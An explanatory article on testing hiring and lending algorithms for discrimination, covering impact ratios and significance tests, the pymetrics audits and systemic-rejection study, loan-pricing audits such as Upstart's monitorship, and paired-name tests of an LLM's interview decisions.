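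Using data from Google and LinkedIn, Acquisti and Fong estimated that at least 10% of the employers, and more likely about 29%, searched for the candidate. The interview rate was 10.7% for the gay candidate and 10.6% for the straight candidate. It was 11.0% for the Muslim candidate and 12.6% for the Christian candidate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap among employers that searched can be larger than the overall gap, because the others saw equivalent applications. If 29% of employers searched, an overall gap of 1.7 percentage points would mean a gap of about 6 points among those that did.

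In strongly Republican counties, the 2016 draft reports interview rates of 22.6% for the Christian candidate and 6.3% for the Muslim candidate. In Democratic counties, both had rates of about 12%. If 29% of employers in the Republican counties looked candidates up online, the gap among those who did would have to be about 57 points, which is implausibly large. Either many more employers searched in those counties or chance inflated the difference. The abstract of the published version of *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks* also reports significant bias against the Muslim candidate in Republican areas, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The abstract reports no significant national difference for either pair of candidates.

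### Background checks for unwanted posts

Background checks are easier to justify than personality tools because they look for specific conduct. An employer may reasonably not want a supervisor who publicly abuses people of other races, regardless of what the posts imply about the person's productivity. The labour law blog OnLabor reported that a speaker at a meeting of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission described a candidate who lost a supervisory job over racist rants on a public Facebook page.

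Vendors also argue that they search more fairly than a curious manager would. In *Social Media Screening for Employment Because*, Fama says that its software detects eight types of misconduct that ordinary background checks miss, and does so in more than 30 languages. The software requires the candidate's consent, according to Fama's *6 Common Misconceptions About Social Media Background Checks*. Asurint says that Fama reads only public content, ignores political affiliation, uses three identifiers to match accounts to people and lets candidates dispute the findings.

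One problem these safeguards address is mistaken identity. Humantic AI, for instance, once connected a pop star's Twitter account to a software engineer with the same name. A profile can also reveal an applicant's religion, disability or pregnancy, and Fisher Phillips warns that the law may treat the employer as knowing whatever its screening tool found. Many companies therefore have someone other than the hiring manager do the search. For this to help, that person must pass on only the relevant posts.

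Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms when the conduct it looks for is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants have posted a real threat. A tool that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 980 will flag about 29 innocent people, perhaps for a joke or a song lyric. About six in ten flagged applicants would have done nothing wrong, so someone needs to read each flagged post in context before the employer rejects anyone.

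## Checking a hiring filter against its real decisions

An employer can test a hiring filter for bias using only a record of whom the filter passed and which group each applicant belongs to. The employer doesn't need to know how the filter works or who would have done the job well. The usual US test is the four-fifths rule, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

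The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind the guidelines and projected a final rule for November 2026, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Even without the guidelines, employers would have a reason to do the calculation, because disparate impact is part of a statute that the EEOC can't repeal.

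### Selection rates, impact ratios and chance

The test has four steps:

1. Take one job and one stage of selection, such as the filter's recommendation.
2. For each group, divide the number of applicants who passed by the number who applied. This is the group's selection rate.
3. Divide each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratios.
4. If a ratio is below 0.8, check whether chance could explain the gap.

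Suppose a filter passes 70 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 50/70, or 0.71, which is below 0.8.

The usual check for chance is a pooled two-proportion z-test. It starts by assuming that the filter passes both groups at the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that rate is the overall one, p = 120/200 = 0.6. If the assumption is right, the gap between groups of n₁ and n₂ people varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)). The z score is the actual gap divided by this number:

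- √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.069
- z = (0.70 − 0.50)/0.069 = 2.9

Chance alone produces a gap with a z score above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so a score of 2.9 is hard to explain by chance.

The ratio and the z score can lead to different conclusions. If 7 of 10 white applicants and 5 of 10 Black applicants pass, the ratio is still 0.71 but z is only 0.9. If 6,000 of 10,000 and 5,800 of 10,000 pass, z is 2.9 but the ratio is 0.97. Under the regulations, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

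The ratio also depends on the cut-off. Suppose 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants score above 0.5, but only 20% and 14% score above 0.7. The ratio is 0.85 at the lower cut-off and 0.70 at the higher one, so an employer that interviews only applicants above 0.7 has to test the ratio at that cut-off. The rule is also easy to pass when nearly everyone is selected. With selection rates of 98% and 90%, the ratio is 0.92, which passes, although the filter rejects people in the second group five times as often.

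### Pooling jobs can hide a gap or create one

The table shows what can go wrong when an employer with many vacancies, or a vendor with many clients, puts all the applications into one calculation.

| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

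Job A has a large gap against Black applicants, and job B has a large gap against white applicants, each with a z score of 2.9. The two gaps cancel out when the data are pooled, but the gap in job B does not help a Black applicant rejected for job A, especially if job B is at another company.

Pooling jobs can also produce a racial gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose job C accepts 80% of all applicants and job D accepts 20%, whatever their race. If 80 of 100 white applicants apply for C and 20 for D, 68 of them pass. If 20 of 100 Black applicants apply for C and 80 for D, only 32 pass. The ratio of the pooled pass rates is 0.47, but only because more of the Black applicants applied for the job with the lower acceptance rate.

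### Four million decisions by one vendor's models

The largest study of a hiring filter's real decisions is by Bommasani and colleagues, who analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored on short games. The applicants came from many countries, and London was the most common city. More than half of the employers had annual revenue of at least $5 billion.

Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues the data under an agreement that let the company remove confidential information but not veto the results. The company's own researchers had earlier pooled the applications and found no group with an impact ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio was 0.90.

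They then tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the z score was at least 1.96.

With hundreds of positions to test, some will fail by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the gaps by how unlikely they would be if chance were the only cause, starting with the most unlikely. Each rank has its own probability limit. With 100 positions, the limit is 0.05% for the first gap, 0.1% for the second, 0.5% for the tenth and so on. The method finds the last gap in the ranking that falls below its limit, and counts that gap and every gap ranked above it as real. On average, this should keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged.

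| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction | Share of the group's applications that went to positions flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 82 positions flagged for Black applicants received 39,986 applications from them. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have passed, or about 29 in every 100. The positions flagged for Asian applicants received 115,317 applications from them, and another 29,320 would have passed at that rate.

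The flagged positions each received about 490 applications from Black applicants, while the other positions tested each received fewer than 170. This difference is partly because a z-test detects a gap more easily when there are more people to compare. Some of the smaller positions may have gaps just as large that the test couldn't distinguish from chance.

The results also varied by type of work. After correction, 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 in sales. These counts are small, and about half of all applications were for positions with no occupation code.

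Few positions had adverse impact by sex alone (17 on women and one on men). The figures were much higher for combinations of race and sex. Positions with adverse impact on Black women received 44% of Black women's applications, and those with adverse impact on Black men received 35% of Black men's applications. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants, because each group is compared with the most selected group, and having more and smaller groups makes it more likely that one has a high selection rate by chance.

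The same problem affects the average impact ratio across positions, which was 0.84 for Black applicants, compared with 0.90 when positions were pooled. Some of that difference is probably noise, because even white applicants, who had the highest pooled selection rate, averaged only 0.96.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own news summary, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the system discriminated against their group. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%. The summary also says that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study can't show an increase because it has no data on whom the same employers would have picked without pymetrics.

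### How far the results can be trusted

About 60% of applicants have no race on record, because some employers stopped pymetrics from asking and some applicants chose not to answer. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted adverse impact because this left many positions with too few people to test. Missing answers also make real gaps harder to confirm. Suppose that, among applicants whose race is on record, 180 of 300 white applicants and 18 of 40 Black applicants passed. The impact ratio is 0.75, but z is only 1.8. If twice as many people had given their race and the pass rates were the same, z would be 2.6. The data could also overstate adverse impact if people who report their race score differently from those who don't.

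The four-fifths rule is a US standard, and only 16% of applicants gave the US as their country (more than half gave none). When a job draws applicants from several countries, a racial gap could partly reflect differences between those countries. The gap could still be harmful, but the employer would need to look for a different cause.

A low impact ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination. An employer can defend a filter by showing that it measures something the job requires, but Bommasani and colleagues had no data on whether pymetrics' games predict good work. They also couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps. They didn't see whom the employers hired, so later interviews may have narrowed or widened the gaps.

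### The vendor had tested its models before use

Pymetrics said it tested every model for adverse impact before using it. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined that claim in the summer of 2020 and published their audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Pymetrics funded the audit, and four of its employees co-wrote the paper. To limit the conflict of interest, the company paid through a grant to Northeastern University before it saw the findings, and the auditors kept the final say over what they published.

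In the version the auditors examined, a model used 64 measurements to tell a client's employees from other players. Pymetrics tested the model on separate data, typically from more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and sex, with equal proportions from each group. If the lowest group pass rate was less than 80% of the highest, pymetrics looked for a fairer combination of measurements. If it found none that also predicted well enough, it could ask the client to choose different employees as examples.

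Some clients divided applicants into three tiers, so pymetrics checked the ratio at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. In the one project where the auditors had full data, the model passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

Wilson and colleagues read the code from seven completed projects and confirmed that it calculated the ratios correctly and did not use race or sex as an input. They also tried to produce a biased model by manipulating the data on current employees, as a client might. Every attempt failed because the software either removed the bias or flagged it.

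The weaker point was that the software did not stop data scientists from skipping the test and uploading a model anyway. To prevent this, Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The auditors also looked at unfinished games. Pymetrics filled in missing measurements with the median for all players, and some groups had more missing data than others, which could have distorted the test. When the auditors filled the gaps with more accurate methods, the ratios hardly changed.

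The audit and the later study can both be right, even though they appear to contradict each other. Pymetrics tested its models on past players, who may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. A model might pass 55% of white players and 50% of Black players in the test set, a ratio of 0.91. Among the people who apply for the job, the same model might pass 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75.

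There are other possible reasons. Pymetrics customised some models for clients, and the audit's conclusions cover only the standard process. The company tested with cutoffs set at percentiles of the scores, while Bommasani and colleagues used a fixed cutoff of 0.5. The auditors also agreed in advance not to examine combinations of race and sex. The published results don't show how much each of these mattered.

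Pymetrics told the auditors that it also tested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any model that failed. Wilson and colleagues did not audit this testing, although it would have caught the gaps found later. They also did not assess whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and concluded that audits won't produce accountability on their own.

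Audits that use real applicants' data can miss the same gaps if they pool the data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example for New York City's audit law appears to combine data from different positions and even different employers. They recommend a separate calculation for each position.

### Rejected by every employer

Someone who fails one employer's filter can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same filter. Suppose two employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, they both reject 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the people who apply to both. If they share one model and one cut-off, they both reject the same 40%.

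Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that used the same model. More often, people applied for several jobs that used different pymetrics models. The decisions on those applications were still related, because 12 of the games were the same for every position and pymetrics reused old results, so one slow game could count against an applicant for most of a year.

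Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got "do not recommend" for all of them, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection. If the decisions had been independent and every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, these shares would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The paper's own baseline is more precise because it uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed shares were still higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

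The figure for ten applications comes from only 522 people, so the 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four applications comes from 35,712 people and is much more reliable. About 84% of applicants appear only once in the data, though many of them will have applied for jobs that pymetrics didn't screen.

### Is the shared vendor to blame?

Rejections can also cluster because some applicants are more likely to be rejected than others. Suppose half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at any employer and the other half have a 60% chance. The average is 40%, and employers decide independently within each half. Two employers will both reject (0.2² + 0.6²)/2, or 20%, of the people who apply to both, instead of the 16% expected if everyone had the same 40% chance. Ten employers will all reject about 0.3% of the people who apply to all ten, nearly 30 times the 0.01% expected with equal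 chances.

The pymetrics data can't show whether the second half are worse at these jobs or just bad at the games. If they are worse at the jobs, careful recruiters with no shared software would often reject the same people.

Bommasani and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing their results with another dataset. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021, and recorded which ones employers answered. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person. With four applications each, 28.9% of these "people" heard from nobody, compared with 33.3% expected if employers decided independently. With ten, the figures were 3.2% and 6.4%. Over the whole dataset, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

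They conclude that the extra rejections may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor. The comparison with Kline and colleagues' data is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the fictional applicants in that data were designed to be about equally appealing. Their rejections would look close to independent even if real applicants rejected by one company tend to be rejected by others that don't share its vendor. A better comparison would follow real people applying to employers that use different vendors.

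The clustering matters to the applicant whatever its cause. If it comes mostly from real differences in ability, using more vendors would do little to reduce it. But if it comes from the quirks of one set of games, a second vendor would give some people a fair chance they don't have now.

### Would applying more widely help?

A model gives the same result every time it scores the same record of an applicant playing its games, so researchers can find out what would have happened if that person had applied elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 of them. None of the 939 was rejected by every model, and the least successful was recommended by 52 models, or about 11%.

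The least successful person could still be rejected for every job they apply for, since nobody applies for 495 kinds of job. If that person picked 25 of the models at random, the chance of 25 rejections would be about 6%. The 52 models that accepted them may also be for jobs in other countries or in occupations they have no training for.

A second, more realistic simulation linked each applicant to the models they had really faced and to any other model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average number of models per applicant from 1.23 to 145. The simulation then drew applications at random from that set. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. They would need more to get an interview, because a recommendation usually only gets an applicant as far as a human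 recruiter.

All these results come from games made by one vendor, pymetrics, and the data end in 2022, a few months after another company bought it. They provide little evidence about the size of the problem in CV screening or with language models. But many large employers still share a vendor. In May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used another vendor, HireVue, according to a report that Bommasani and colleagues cite. Buying from different vendors may not prevent the problem, because vendors can build their products on the same underlying model or training data.

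An employer can calculate impact ratios from its own records, but it can't detect systemic rejection because it doesn't know where else its applicants applied or what happened there. A vendor with many clients often has that information. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that government agencies use their investigative powers to get such data from vendors, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. They add that their findings may make other vendors less willing to share data voluntarily.

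## Checking loan decisions for unequal treatment

Testing a lender's decisions is much like testing a hiring filter, with two complications. A loan has a price as well as a yes or no, and most lenders don't know their applicants' race. The test has four steps:

1. Collect the outcome of each application: approval or refusal and, for approved loans, the interest rate and fees.
2. Find out or estimate which group each applicant belongs to.
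3. Choose which differences between applicants to allow for, such as credit score or income. These are the controls.
4. Compare the groups' outcomes with and without the controls.

For approvals, the impact ratio works as it does in hiring. For prices, auditors often use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation of all the rates. If Black borrowers pay 22% on average, white borrowers pay 20.5% and the standard deviation is 6 points, the result is 1.5/6, or 0.25.

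An audit's result depends on which outcome it measures. *Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy* finds that, among existing US mortgages insured by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Black and Hispanic borrowers pay interest rates over half a percentage point higher than white borrowers do. Most of this gap arises because white borrowers are more likely to refinance or move when interest rates fall. An auditor who used the rates people pay today would blame lenders' original offers for a gap that mostly developed later.

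### Estimating an applicant's race

US mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race and sex and report the answers to the government. For most other loans, US rules generally forbid lenders to ask. The ban is meant to stop lenders from using the answers, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect.

Auditors therefore estimate race, often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The method multiplies the two pieces of information for each group:

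- Black: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- White: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The estimated chance that she is Black is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 75%. An auditor can classify everyone above a threshold, such as 80%, as Black, or count this applicant as 75% Black and 25% white. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax used the second approach when it tested the model of the online lending platform Upstart. The firm estimated sex from first names and took age from dates of birth. It did not test for gaps affecting Native American or multiracial applicants, because the method is too unreliable for them.

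Random errors in classifying applicants by race make a gap in approval rates look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. If a quarter of the people classified as Black are really white, and a tenth of those classified as white are really Black, the measured rates will be about 58% and 45%, and the measured ratio will be 0.78.

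Errors linked to neighbourhood can instead exaggerate the gap in approval rates. Suppose 60 of 100 Black applicants live in mostly Black areas, where the lender approves 35% of them, and 40 live in mixed areas, where it approves 55%. Their overall approval rate is 43%, but a method that identifies only the first 60 as Black will put it at 35%. If the lender approves 60% of white applicants, the estimated ratio of Black to white approval rates will be about 0.58 instead of 0.72.

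Counting people in proportion to their probabilities avoids these all-or-nothing mistakes, but it can miss even blatant discrimination. Suppose a neighbourhood has equal numbers of Black and white applicants, and the method gives each of them a 50% chance of being Black. If the lender approved every white applicant and refused every Black one, the measured approval rate would be 50% for both groups.

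### How a control shrinks a gap

In the next example, the lender approves far fewer Black applicants overall but treats people with similar credit scores almost alike.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High credit score | 720 of 800 (90%) | 352 of 400 (88%) | 2 points |
| Low credit score | 100 of 200 (50%) | 282 of 600 (47%) | 3 points |
| Everyone | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 634 of 1,000 (63.4%) | 18.6 points |

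If the lender had approved Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants in each row, it would have approved 660 of them instead of 634. The gap after controlling for credit score is therefore 2.6 points, and the difference in scores accounts for the other 16 points. A regression does the same kind of calculation with many controls at once.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 2.6-point figure is the better guide to disparate treatment because it compares applicants the lender should have seen as similar. For disparate impact, Relman Colfax argues that an auditor of a fully automated model should start with the whole gap. The credit score may itself cause the gap, and another score might predict default as well with a smaller gap. Controlling for the score would hide this possibility, and credit scores are also less accurate for minority applicants. Federal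 credit rules no longer cover disparate impact, but a lender can still use the whole gap to decide which parts of its model to examine.

Leaving out a control can be just as misleading. For decades, the mortgage data that lenders reported to the government did not include credit scores. A researcher using only those data could have mistaken the 18.6 points in the table for unequal treatment.

A middle position is to allow only controls that concern a borrower's ability and willingness to repay. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) base their analysis in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* on this reading of US law. Under this reading, a lender couldn't justify charging Hispanic borrowers more by showing that they compare fewer offers, because comparing offers has nothing to do with the risk of default.

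### Mortgage approvals by software and by people

Mortgage lenders often run an application through government-backed underwriting software before deciding on it. The software does not use race, and lenders can set stricter standards. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses confidential records that include both the software's recommendation and the lender's decision.

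The software was less likely to recommend approval for minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. In Bhutta and colleagues' 2021 draft, these recommendations explained part of the gap in refusal rates, and together with the risk factors in the records they explained most of it. In the published version, the remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points.

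Even that gap may not be due to bias, because the records leave out some things that lenders consider. Researchers can check this using the software's recommendations. The software doesn't use race, so it should recommend approval equally often for white and minority applicants who are alike in everything it uses. If its recommendations still differ between the groups after controlling for the recorded risk factors, the groups must also differ in factors missing from the records. Bhutta and colleagues found evidence of such factors and concluded that they explain at least some of the gap in lenders' refusals.

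This is the most convincing of the mortgage approval studies. Its result is fairly reassuring about loan officers but less so about the software, because the study treats credit scores and debt as legitimate reasons for refusal without testing whether other criteria would work as well. It also can't include people whom a lender discouraged from applying, as ABA Banking Journal notes. The article appeared in 2025, but its first draft is from 2021, so the results may not apply to lenders' newest models.

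A study by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, found a slightly larger gap in applications from 2020. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* reports that, after statistical controls, refusal rates for Black and Hispanic applicants were 2 to 3 percentage points higher than for white applicants.

### Interest rates at online and traditional lenders

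Loan prices are easier to test for unequal treatment when someone other than the lender bears the risk of default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee many US mortgages in return for fees based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. When two loans carry the same fee, default risk gives the lender little reason to charge one borrower more. Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insurance also protects lenders against most of the loss from default.

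Bartlett and colleagues compared interest rates on both types of loan. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly higher rates than white borrowers with equivalent risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The researchers estimated that the difference cost minority borrowers over $450 million a year.

Online lenders' gaps were similar to those of other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. People still quote a figure from a 2019 draft, that online lenders discriminated about 40% less, but it isn't in the published abstract.

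The interest rate is also only part of a loan's price. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called discount points, to get a lower rate. In *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*, Hollier (2020) reports that Federal Reserve economists found that Black and Hispanic borrowers had rates 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points higher than white borrowers but paid fewer points, which offset the difference. On a $200,000 loan, the rate gap comes to $40 to $60 in the first year. The offset rules out unequal pricing only if lenders offer everyone the same combinations of rates and points. A borrower who is offered worse combinations may pay few points because the lower rates aren't worth the fee.

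The FDIC study included points and still found a gap. On a $200,000 conventional loan to buy a home, Black borrowers paid $1,583 more than similar white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid $1,725 more, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance*. On FHA loans, the gap was about $540 for Black borrowers and $26 for Hispanic borrowers. The evidence of unequal pricing is therefore stronger for conventional loans, and the amounts are modest compared with the cost of a mortgage.

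### Automation and loans to Black-owned businesses

The Paycheck Protection Program lent $806 billion to small US businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders chose which firms to serve, but default risk hardly mattered because the government guaranteed the loans. Researchers could therefore test for unequal treatment with little need to account for differences in default risk.

In *Racial Disparities in Access to Small Business Credit*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues compared firms that got loans, controlling for postcode, industry, loan size, approval date and other characteristics. Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from an online lender. According to NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), Black-owned firms were least likely to borrow from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgement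 probably played the largest part.

These figures could mean that Black business owners prefer online lenders. The published version, *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024), has better evidence about automation. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, their lending to Black-owned firms increased. Black business owners also relied most on online lenders in areas with high racial animus. Howell and colleagues conclude that differences in how owners applied, their existing bank relationships, business performance and fraud can't fully explain the results.

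The researchers attribute the improvement to three effects: automation made small loans worthwhile, let banks serve more places and removed human bias from decisions. Only the third concerns unequal treatment. The study also provides little evidence about credit scoring, since the software mostly processed applications and didn't need to predict default. A bank that automated ordinary loans would also have to choose a model to predict default, and that model could create a new gap between groups.

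### Upstart

Inquiries into a single lender can examine the model itself. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, alleged in a report that borrowers paid more for loans because they had attended colleges serving mainly minority students. The report named Upstart, which disputed the conclusions. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have Relman Colfax monitor Upstart's model.

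Before the tests began, Upstart changed how its model used education. It started grouping colleges by graduates' incomes instead of admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. If graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of one of them earn $44,000, the model treats that college as 10% above the average for all colleges. Relman Colfax did not test the earlier version, so its findings neither confirm nor refute the original allegation.

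The first results cover people who applied in early 2021. Relman Colfax assigned every applicant the same loan amount and term, applied the pricing limits of one large partner bank and compared the groups without controls. It treated an approval gap as large enough to matter if the impact ratio was below 0.9. It chose a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule, reasoning that a lender can adjust an automated model more easily than an employer can replace a hiring test. It treated an interest rate gap as large enough to matter if the standardised difference was above 0.30.

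Black applicants had an impact ratio below 0.9. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above 0.9. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants did better than the groups they were compared with. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports that the ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.9 in early 2022. The public reports leave out many exact results as commercially sensitive, so it is hard to judge how large the gap was.

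Black, Hispanic and female applicants also got somewhat higher interest rates, though none of the differences exceeded the limit of 0.30. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) overstates this result by saying that the test found no pricing disparities. The 1.5-point gap in the earlier example would also fall below the limit. The partner bank in the test accepted the highest interest rates, so a stricter bank might have refused some of these applicants instead of charging them more.

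Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race or sex, which is an input that predicts default solely or largely because it is correlated with the trait. Some inputs predicted well whether a borrower was 62 or older, but age didn't appear to be the main reason they predicted default. The test couldn't rule out proxies that the model creates by combining inputs.

The approval gap does not prove that Upstart broke the law, and Relman Colfax says such gaps are not unusual in credit models. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax says that Upstart adopted nearly all its recommendations, but they never agreed on how much less accurate a fairer model could be. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the gap an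 industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores.

### Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. They and others suspected that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, was discriminating against women.

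The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. The department ran a regression on nearly 400,000 applications from New York and concluded that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked the bank to explain its decisions about people who had complained to the department. In every case, the bank cited lawful factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments.

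Couples who shared their finances often assumed they were entitled to the same credit limit. But one spouse might be named on the mortgage and hold several cards while the other had a single card, so their credit files differed considerably.

The result also depends on which factors the regression controls for. If wives are named on the mortgage less often than their husbands, they may have less credit history, and a regression that controls for credit history compares them with men who also have little. It can show that the bank treated similar applicants alike, but not whether women got lower limits on average. The report doesn't list the controls or give average limits for men and women. The department acknowledges that credit scores can reflect past discrimination even when a lender follows the law.

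It criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. New cardholders had to wait six months to appeal their credit limits, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints became public.

### Earnest

Massachusetts settled its case against Earnest, a student loan company, in 2025, so no court ruled on the claims. In the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the state makes allegations about both the company's models and its staff. Earnest denies the allegations and denies breaking the law.

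The state alleges that, until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the cohort default rate, which is the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. A borrower who had never missed a payment could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. According to the state, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised, but the document contains no approval rates or impact ratios.

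The state also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, that until June 2023 it automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, and that it gave inaccurate reasons in refusal notices. According to the state, until 2018 underwriters could override the model on approvals and prices without the senior approval that written policies required. An underwriter could, for example, offer a discount to someone at a top law firm. Some applicants in similar financial positions allegedly got different results.

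Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, and report to the state on its compliance. It must keep records of each application's inputs, score and outcome, which an auditor would need to repeat the tests. It also agreed to end the green card rule, not to use cohort default rates or college rankings in its models, and not to ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.

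## Testing with applications that differ only in a name or trait

Real applicants are never quite alike, so a comparison of their results can miss a difference that nobody recorded. In a paired test, the tester avoids this problem by submitting two applications that differ only in the name or another trait and comparing the results. Economists developed the method by sending fictional CVs to human employers. It suits language models even better, because a tester can submit thousands of pairs without wasting a recruiter's time.

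The method tests for disparate treatment and can miss disparate impact. Pymetrics' models didn't use race, so two people with identical game results would get the same score and a paired test would show no gap. Yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions they tested.

### Counting the pairs that matter

For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level US jobs and built four pairs of fictional applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name typical of white Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave these answers:

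| Answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same for both names | 22,628 |
| "Yes" only for the white-coded name | 953 |
| "Yes" only for the Black-coded name | 443 |
| Total | 24,024 |

The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Only the 1,396 pairs in which the two names got different answers contribute to it, because a pair with the same answer affects both names equally.

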